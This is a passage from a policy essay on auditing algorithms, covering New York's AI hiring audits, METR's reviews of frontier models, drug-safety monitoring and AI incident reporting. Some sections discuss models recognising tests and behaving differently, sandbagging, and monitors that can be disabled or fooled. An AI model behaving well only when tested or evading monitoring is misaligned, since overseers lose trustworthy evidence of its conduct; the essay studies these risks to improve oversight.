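The rate is then between 0.255 and 0.505, and the impact ratio is between 0.64 and 1.26. Women could therefore be at a clear disadvantage or a clear advantage, despite the published figure of 0.85.

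Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to real audits. They collected all 116 they could find up to early November 2024, and 83 per cent of these lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it puts all of these applicants in one group. When the researchers assumed that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Without adjustment, 53 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

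For tools that give scores rather than decisions, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The audit would be accurate but would miss the disparity in who gets interviewed.

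An employer may also rely on an audit that pools results from several companies using the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data was the employer's own. When there is too little real data, the law allows test data, which 16 per cent of the audit reports used. In at least one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats anyone.

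### Who complied and who checked

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The others didn't necessarily break New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law, a situation the 2024 paper calls "null compliance."

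Audits were also hard to find. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public collection kept by the city, and some employers erased each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Rejected applicants also couldn't complain unless they knew that a tool had assessed them.

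In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe the department's response to the comptroller's audit. Their firm sells these bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The department saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

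That may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for data-driven investigations, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Fines can reach 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so serious enforcement could make it expensive for an employer to judge its own tool exempt.

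### Outside reviews of leading models

Reviewers of leading models have had much deeper access than New York's auditors, but on terms the developers agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done many of these reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence the public report disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

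METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It also states that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

The evidence for this varied in strength. METR could measure how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, and the reliability of those statements depends on the companies' candour and knowledge of their own training. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic for this work.

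Evaluators' access at Anthropic grew during the year. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help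 competitors.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic didn't prevent METR from publishing this disagreement. Readers still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust, so the arrangement made Anthropic easier to audit but not much more transparent to the public.

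OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Both companies refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets the company decide much of the scope, whereas Local Law 144 makes audits mandatory but requires very little of them.

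### Levels of assurance

A reader of an audit needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, with very rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
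| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

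In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice had reached level 1. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and considered level 4 infeasible for now. METR's months of work with internal evidence at Anthropic go beyond level 1 in several ways. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo, so they have both experience of audits and an interest in the demand for them.

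From level 3 upwards, Brundage and colleagues would also bar the audited company from paying its auditor. In New York, employers hire their own auditors, who may fear losing a client if they report bad results. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the independence of evaluators of leading models, and about the science behind their tests.

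### Models that recognise a test

An audit based on tests is reliable only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that behaved differently under audit conditions. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

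Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it otherwise fails once in 100 uses, it will fail only one test in 1,000. If a model passes 10,000 tests but recognised all but 1,000 of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 in 1,000, ten times the limit if it had recognised none. Even that assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use.

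Nobody knows what share of tests models recognise as tests. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning underestimates this share, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did in the blackmail test.

Auditors can make tests more realistic, which seemed to help in Anthropic's experiments. They can also read the model's unedited reasoning, as METR did, or examine its internals for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, which Brundage and colleagues include at level 2. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to confirm that the model under test is the one the public uses, and to keep the developer from observing the tests, since a developer who knows the questions can train the model on them. None of these measures lets the auditor correct the results exactly. As a further check, auditors could compare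 test results with records of real use.

### Proving a check without showing the model

Companies often refuse access because their models and data are valuable or private. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza and colleagues have built a framework for using such proofs in audits.

Suppose an employer wants to prove that its secret hiring model gave an applicant a certain score. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Software then rewrites the model's calculation, $C$, as a long series of additions and multiplications. Steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become entries in a fixed table. The employer has to prove that it knows secret weights $w$ such that

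$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $x$ is the applicant's data and $y$ is the score.

The employer encodes all the intermediate results of its calculation in a polynomial, and the auditor checks the polynomial at a few random points instead of repeating the calculation. This works because two different polynomials of degree $d$ or less can agree at no more than $d$ points. If $d$ is a million and there are $10^{76}$ points to choose from, the chance that a false polynomial matches the correct one at a random point is at most one in $10^{70}$.

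Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits on demand rather than for every output of a busy system. Proving only a random sample of outputs takes less. If a company secretly used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

The proof covers only the calculation. An employer could prove that its impact ratio is 0.85 on a certain set of records, but the proof would be just as valid if the employer had left out half the rejected women or if the scores came from a random-number function. Similarly, a proof that a chatbot passed 10,000 safety tests would not show whether it had detected that it was being tested. The proof also can't determine whether 0.85 is good enough. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this and leave the judgment about compliance to human auditors.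 The method is useful where the standard is exact and the data come from someone the auditor trusts.

### Whether an auditor has to understand the system

Some researchers argue that auditors don't need to understand a model if they examine how people build and run it. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues use financial auditing as their example. Their auditors would check whether the operator assessed the risks beforehand, whether the system keeps a record from which investigators can reconstruct a failure, and whether it follows local rules. They would answer yes or no for each rule. The record would work like an aircraft's flight recorder, which has helped make flying safer. The researchers say that disclosing known risks is critical even when nobody can explain the algorithm.

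The danger is that the procedure replaces what it was meant to protect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how this happened in American government. Courts couldn't judge the technical decisions of expert agencies, so they increasingly checked whether the agencies had kept records and given reasons. The requirements grew until changing a single number in an air-quality standard took three years and a 200-page preamble. A process audit of an AI developer could likewise confirm that a safety review took place without showing whether the review was any good.

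Technical audits avoid this by testing the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Such an audit works for any kind of model, and the paper describes its results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee is too strong for a system that may recognise tests or whose settings change after the audit. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way.

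New York's experience supports the view of Verma and colleagues that auditors don't need to understand how a system works, at least when the standard is about outcomes. Opening up the algorithms would not have fixed the city's weak audits, which were weak because data were missing, the law set no minimum, employers decided whether it applied to them, and the city hardly checked.

METR's reviews of leading models involve a harder kind of standard, because METR has to judge what a system might do in situations that have not yet arisen. Neither records of past outcomes nor proof that the company followed its procedures can settle this. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. But METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Access can only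 bring an auditor's understanding up to the developer's.

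## The record of drug safety and whether it carries over to AI

Doctors prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands. Regulators accept this because they rely on trials before a drug goes on sale and on monitoring afterwards. Several writers have proposed treating AI the same way. Their proposal assumes that this system has worked well for drugs and that AI resembles drugs in the ways that make trials and monitoring work.

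### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in cells and animals. It then gives the drug to a small group of people to find a tolerable dose, to a larger group to see whether it seems to help, and finally to hundreds or thousands of patients in randomised trials. In these trials, chance determines who gets the new drug and who gets a placebo or an existing treatment. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large difference in their health afterwards is probably due to the drug.

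The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required at least two adequate, well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Speaking for the agency in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.*, Kweder (2004) explained that it approves a drug only if the demonstrated benefit outweighs the known risks for the intended patients. Doctors can then read on the label what the drug is for, how much to give and which risks appeared in the trials.

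Testing a drug doesn't require knowing how it works, because a trial only compares results. Doctors use lithium to treat bipolar disorder, and the FDA first approved it in 1970, according to the label on the page *Lithium Carbonate*. The label text at DrugCentral still describes how it stabilises mood as "unknown". But doctors know that lithium becomes toxic at concentrations close to those that help, so the label advises them not to start treatment unless prompt blood tests are available.

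### What the trials miss

MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If 500 patients take the drug, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them will have a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. A harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial.

Monitoring after approval is meant to catch such harms. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected reactions, and companies often run further studies. The FDA can then warn doctors, add a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) to the label, or remove the drug from the market.

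*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 per cent) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication. The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval. Drugs that had gone through accelerated approval, a faster route that can rest on less evidence, had problems at about 2.2 times the rate of other drugs.

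These figures show that approval leaves many serious risks undiscovered and that monitoring finds some of them, but they cannot show how many monitoring misses. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so in most cases doctors kept using the drug and learned more about when to avoid it.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer study, found a higher rate, with later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. But it also counted additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not. By their narrower definition, the number would be at most 12.

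Removal is also rare over the long run. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78, and manufacturers discontinued the other 88, often for commercial reasons.

### How a signal emerges from reports

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one drug, and 20 of them name a certain liver disease. Among 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 200 name it.

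| | Reports naming the disease | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

$$\frac{20/1{,}000}{200/100{,}000} = \frac{0.02}{0.002} = 10$$

Chance would rarely produce a ratio this high with so many reports, since the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 16. But the calculation leaves out how many people took the drug, so the ratio doesn't mean that the drug makes the disease ten times as likely. If 10,000 people took it, the 20 reported cases amount to one in 500 patients, and if 10 million did, one in 500,000.

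The ratio also depends on what else people report. A second drug might have the same number of users and the same 20 cases of liver disease, but also cause a lot of nausea and so have 10,000 reports in total. Liver disease would then make up 0.2 per cent of the second drug's reports and the ratio would be 1, so only the first drug would produce a signal, even though both are equally dangerous to the liver.

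Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, compared official reports with the reactions that researchers found when they searched intensively. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. The median was still 85 per cent in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that only 4 per cent of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, reached the national monitoring programme.

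If the same share of reports were missing for every drug and every reaction, the ratio would still be 10, because all four numbers would shrink in the same proportion. However, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* warns that under-reporting may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions. Another German analysis, *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, adds that a drug's newness and media attention can also affect reporting. If news coverage made doctors five times as likely to report liver disease in patients on this drug, a true ratio of 2 would appear to be nearly 10. A high ratio is therefore a reason to examine the cases and start a proper study.

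### Vioxx

Reports of side effects work best for rare, distinctive illnesses. A doctor whose patient loses skin soon after starting a drug may well suspect the drug, but heart attacks are so common that an extra one attracts no attention. This made it hard to establish the danger of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, which was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials. Kweder told a US Senate committee that the data from these trials showed no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, disagreed at the same hearing (*Testimony of David J. Graham*, 2004). He cited a Merck study from before approval in which the risk of heart attack was nearly seven times as high with Vioxx.

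In 2000, an 8,000-patient trial called VIGOR found about five times as many heart attacks with high-dose Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. According to NEJM Clinician, Merck's researchers explained the difference by saying that naproxen protected the heart. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. The trial couldn't settle the matter because it had no placebo group, since a placebo would have left arthritis patients without pain relief. A plausible account of the mechanism made an alarming result easier to discount.

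In April 2002 the FDA added the heart-attack findings to the label, but Graham testified that this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed more heart attacks and strokes in patients who had taken it for more than 18 months. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

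Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got that range by applying the risks in Merck's trials to the whole country. His own study of patient records led to a lower estimate of nearly 28,000, which he considered extremely conservative.

The two witnesses also disagreed about the FDA. Kweder credited the agency with insisting that Merck monitor heart risks in its long-term trials. Graham blamed a conflict of interest at the agency, where the office that had approved the drug also decided whether to act on later evidence against it. AI developers face a similar conflict when they judge whether a model they have already released is safe.

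Public anger over Vioxx contributed to a 2007 law that required the FDA to look for drug risks in health-care data. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* describes the resulting Sentinel Initiative, which began in 2008. Searching patient records makes the system less dependent on doctors to suspect a drug and report it.

### The case for accuracy without explanation

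In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited drugs such as lithium to defend opaque AI in medicine. He argued that medical theories are often unreliable. For example, surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning, but trials showed they were wrong. When theories are this unreliable, careful tests of whether a treatment works are better evidence than an explanation of why it should. On London's view, doctors may rely on an opaque system for a specific task if studies have shown that it does that task accurately.

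In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote, but disagree with, London's warning that without evidence of some offsetting benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose an opaque system detects 95 per cent of cancers and a readable one 90 per cent. Among 10,000 people with cancer, the readable system would miss 500 more.

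In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) caution against requiring explanations of black-box models. A readable model is its own explanation, but for a black box somebody has to construct one afterwards, usually with a second model that approximates the first. If regulators required explanations, they argue, doctors would get these approximations. Their objection doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal to use readable models from the start.

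One well-known case seems to count against London. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' risk low. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

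London answers that the network correctly predicted what it had been trained to predict, who dies under standard care, but that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. This is correct, but somebody first has to notice that the two tasks differ. In this case, people noticed because they could see how asthma affected the score. A trial that assigned patients to care with or without the network would also have exposed the problem, but patients might have died as a result.

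### Doctors and patients as part of the system

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system may not benefit patients, because that depends on what doctors do with its output. They cite evidence that people often reject advice even from an algorithm that performs well, especially if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. For example, if an opaque system flags 90 of 100 wrong diagnoses but doctors accept only half of its corrections, 45 patients benefit. If a readable system flags only 80 but doctors accept three quarters of its corrections, 60 benefit.

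Those acceptance rates are invented, and real explanations have had mixed effects, as in the experiment with radiologists. The objection is therefore best read as a demand to test doctors and the system together and measure patients' health. London also asks for trials that measure effects on patients, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

A trial doesn't address the further objection that opaque advice makes care less respectful. Patients ask why they received a diagnosis, and some can't accept it or continue an unpleasant treatment until they get an answer. They may also have to choose between a longer life and fewer side effects. A doctor who merely passes on a system's recommendation can't tell them which of their circumstances led to it, or whether it reflects what they care about.

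Lithium is a weaker precedent for trusting opaque AI than it first appears. A doctor can't explain how lithium steadies mood, but can tell the patient why it suits them: they have the disorder the trials studied, they resemble the people who took part, and a known share of those people improved. When an AI system gives an opaque recommendation, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient affected it. This objection allows for exceptions, such as when the doctor can confirm the recommendation independently, or when a patient with little to lose agrees to try it.

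The objection is strongest for choices between treatments. It is weaker for a system that checks retinal scans for one disease, because the doctor can describe its error rates, as they would lithium's success rate, and can often confirm the result with another test.

### Randomised trials of algorithms

In a 2021 article for Harvard Business Review, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms which affect loans, jobs and prison sentences should go through randomised trials, as drugs do, perhaps under an agency like the FDA. One reason is that predictions can be self-fulfilling. If every employer uses an algorithm that rates someone as a poor worker, that person stays unemployed, which appears to confirm the rating.

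In Véliz's design, the algorithm scores all applicants, but its scores decide the outcome for only a randomly chosen half. People assess the other half. Suppose recruiters hire 100 people from their half, including 40 whom the algorithm would have rejected. If those 40 do as well as the other 60, the algorithm would probably have been wrong to reject them.

The employer still learns nothing about applicants whom both the recruiters and the algorithm would reject, unless it hires some of them at random. A trial at one company can't show what happens when all companies use the same algorithm. Véliz also suggests that trials would reveal whether an algorithm relies on causes rather than correlations, but they would show only whether using it leads to better results than not using it. An algorithm could pass by exploiting a correlation that disappears the following year.

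Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, also argues that society can use things it doesn't understand if it tests them thoroughly. His oldest example is the smallpox vaccine of the 1790s, which worked long before anyone discovered viruses. But he considers an FDA-style regime impractical for a digital technology as complex as AI, and expects courts to demand more testing instead. He also warns that expensive tests would favour the largest companies, as they have in the drug industry.

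### How closely AI resembles a drug

A drug's active ingredient stays the same, so evidence about its safety can accumulate over decades. Patients who take lithium today take the same substance as patients in the early trials. But developers replace AI models often, and few chatbot models stay in use for the 4.2 years it typically took for a drug's first safety problem to emerge.

When another manufacturer copies an established drug, regulators usually accept proof that the copy delivers the same ingredient into the blood at the same rate, without requiring the original trials again. Nobody has a comparable test for two versions of an AI model. Emergent misalignment shows why such a test would be hard to devise, because brief training on insecure code changed how models answered unrelated questions. A hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the version it tested, but it then misses later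 improvements.

Drugs usually harm one patient at a time, because their effects depend on each person's genes, illnesses and other medicines. Regulators can therefore react to early cases before most of the harm occurs, although they were slow to do so with Vioxx. Copies of an AI model can all fail on the same day, for example after a faulty update or after someone publishes a way around its safeguards. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy within minutes, whereas a recalled drug stays in people's homes. The company can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

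The label also limits what a drug's evidence has to cover. The FDA approved lithium for bipolar I disorder in patients aged seven or older. Doctors may prescribe drugs for other purposes, but they know when they are going beyond the evidence. An AI device that reads one kind of scan has a similarly narrow use, and regulators can monitor it much as they monitor other medical devices. But the same general chatbot may draft a contract, discuss a user's depression and write software, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. London's argument requires proof of accuracy at a specific task, so it supports using the scan reader but not unrestricted use of the chatbot.

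A drug also can't detect that it is in a trial. Researchers often conceal from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, because knowing could change how they behave. But medical researchers have no experience with a treatment that might itself behave differently when tested, as some language models may.

Randomised trials could help with this difficulty. If a hospital randomly assigns real patients to doctors with or without an AI system, the system receives the same inputs as in ordinary use, with little to indicate a test. But researchers can't ethically run such a trial to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and even a large trial would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a billion uses. For those risks, developers depend on artificial tests, which a model may be able to distinguish from ordinary use.

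### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

With 1,500 drugs there are about 1.1 million possible pairs, and nobody could run a trial of each. Pharmacologists can predict many dangerous combinations anyway, because they know how the body removes drugs. When a patient takes a drug regularly, its concentration in the blood settles at

$$C = \frac{R}{K}$$

where $R$ is the rate at which the drug enters the blood and $K$, the clearance, is the volume of blood that the body clears of it per hour. If a second drug reduces the clearance to a fifth, the concentration of the first rises fivefold, as if the patient had taken five times the dose.

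Mibefradil, a blood-pressure drug, blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down many other medicines. Bindel and Seifert list it among the popular drugs that left the US market and give significant interactions as the reason. Once researchers know which enzyme a drug blocks, they can identify the medicines that depend on that enzyme and warn against taking them with the drug, even if no patient has yet tried the combination.

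Partial knowledge of how a drug works can still be useful. The kidneys remove lithium from the body, so doctors can expect that drugs that slow this process, including some common painkillers, may raise lithium to a toxic level. They can predict this without knowing how lithium affects mood.

Other harms are much harder to foresee. Bindel and Seifert distinguish side effects related to a drug's intended action from those that are not. Prenylamine, a drug for the heart and blood vessels, disturbed the heartbeat, a kind of harm doctors might have looked for. Danthron, a laxative, had the potential to cause cancer, which nobody could have inferred from how it relieved constipation.

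AI researchers have also predicted a few failures from a mechanism. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted that the small model would miscount brackets in very long lists. But knowing that mechanism doesn't help predict how the model handles other tasks. Pharmacologists can predict many drug interactions because a small number of enzymes process a large share of all medicines. Nobody has found a similarly short list of mechanisms for predicting how a language model will behave with a new tool, a new kind of user or another model.

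## Observation of AI systems in use

People discover many of an AI system's faults only by observing it in use, which takes more than collecting complaints. Suppose a hospital learns that an AI scan reader has missed 12 tumours. To interpret that number, the hospital needs to know how many scans the system has read, and it needs someone to have decided whether a miss that a doctor corrected counts as harm. The hospital learns of the misses only if someone later finds the tumours and connects them with the earlier scans. That person then needs somewhere to report them, and whoever receives the report needs the power to restrict or withdraw the system.

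### Reporting systems for AI

In 2021 the medical researcher Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes what it would involve. Hospitals would keep testing a system after approval, on data from other periods, institutions and kinds of clinic, and would ask staff and patients how it affected care. Anyone who deals with the system could report a suspected "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the exact version, the software that prepared the data, and the events that led up to the error. Hospitals would describe these details in standard terms, because otherwise two reports of the same fault might look unrelated.

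Investigators then have to find out whether the AI caused the harm. When doctors suspect a drug, they can stop it, see whether the reaction goes away, and occasionally give it again. Balendran and colleagues suggest an equivalent for AI, in which investigators rerun the system under the same conditions and then test each part separately, from the scanner to the person who read the output. This can be easier than retesting a drug, because rerunning a frozen model repeatedly puts no patient at risk. But it requires the exact input and model version, so the hospital must have kept both.

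For AI in general, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports initially be required only for a short list of severe events, with lesser harms reported voluntarily. They argue that a long or vague list would overwhelm the regulator with minor reports. But a short list covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. Unforeseen harms would be reported only voluntarily, and the paper acknowledges that voluntary systems miss many events.

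People also need to feel safe reporting. In the United States, pilots who voluntarily report a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System are protected from civil liability and from penalties such as suspension of their flying certificate. Gailmard and colleagues found no formal protection for people who report to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-governmental group. An employee who reports their company's failure there may risk their job.

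### What the US device database has yielded

Medicine has the longest record of incident reporting for AI. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked a set of 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Companies had classified 91 per cent of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths. Nothing in the text of either death report suggested that the device was responsible.

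Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of reports, compared with about 85 per cent for devices without AI. This conflicts with its table, in which the four most reported product types make up only 82 per cent. Even if the lower figure is correct, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

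The concentration of reports doesn't show that those two products are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used them, and their makers may have been more diligent about reporting. Some of the glucose reports describe mistakes by users, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

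Many reports also lacked the facts an investigator would need first:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 per cent figure may be too high, because the paper's counts (610 of 943) come to 65 per cent. The missing locations matter particularly for AI, because a system that works in one hospital may fail on another hospital's patients.

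Later counts are larger but no easier to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices, or 5.2 per cent of the devices it examined. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only about 115 of these mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The studies used different lists and periods, so their totals don't show a trend.

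One device in the Reuters investigation guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in the following four years, or about nine times as many per year. The reports don't rule out that surgeons also used the device nine times as often, in which case the number of reports per operation didn't change. Two patients who had strokes have sued. The device's current owner says that no credible evidence connects the AI with any injury.

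Recalls offer one way to check how many faults the reports miss. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices and found nothing on 826 of them. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, typically 458 days after authorisation, 22 were among those 826. The reports were still informative, because 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7 per cent of those in neither. Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they could have missed reports that used a different name.

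Recalls were also more common among devices without a clinical performance study (7.8 per cent) than among those with one (2.6 per cent), though much of that gap may have other causes. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent risk of recall within a year if it had no study and a 3.7 per cent risk if it had one. Both estimates were very uncertain.

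Reports are of little use if nobody has time to read them. According to Tuoi Tre News, an FDA unit that assessed AI in medical imaging lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

A report about one patient often can't show that an AI system is wrong. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That needn't be an error, because an 80 per cent chance implies that one in five such patients will be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that figure have the disease, something is badly wrong, but no one could tell from a single patient's file.

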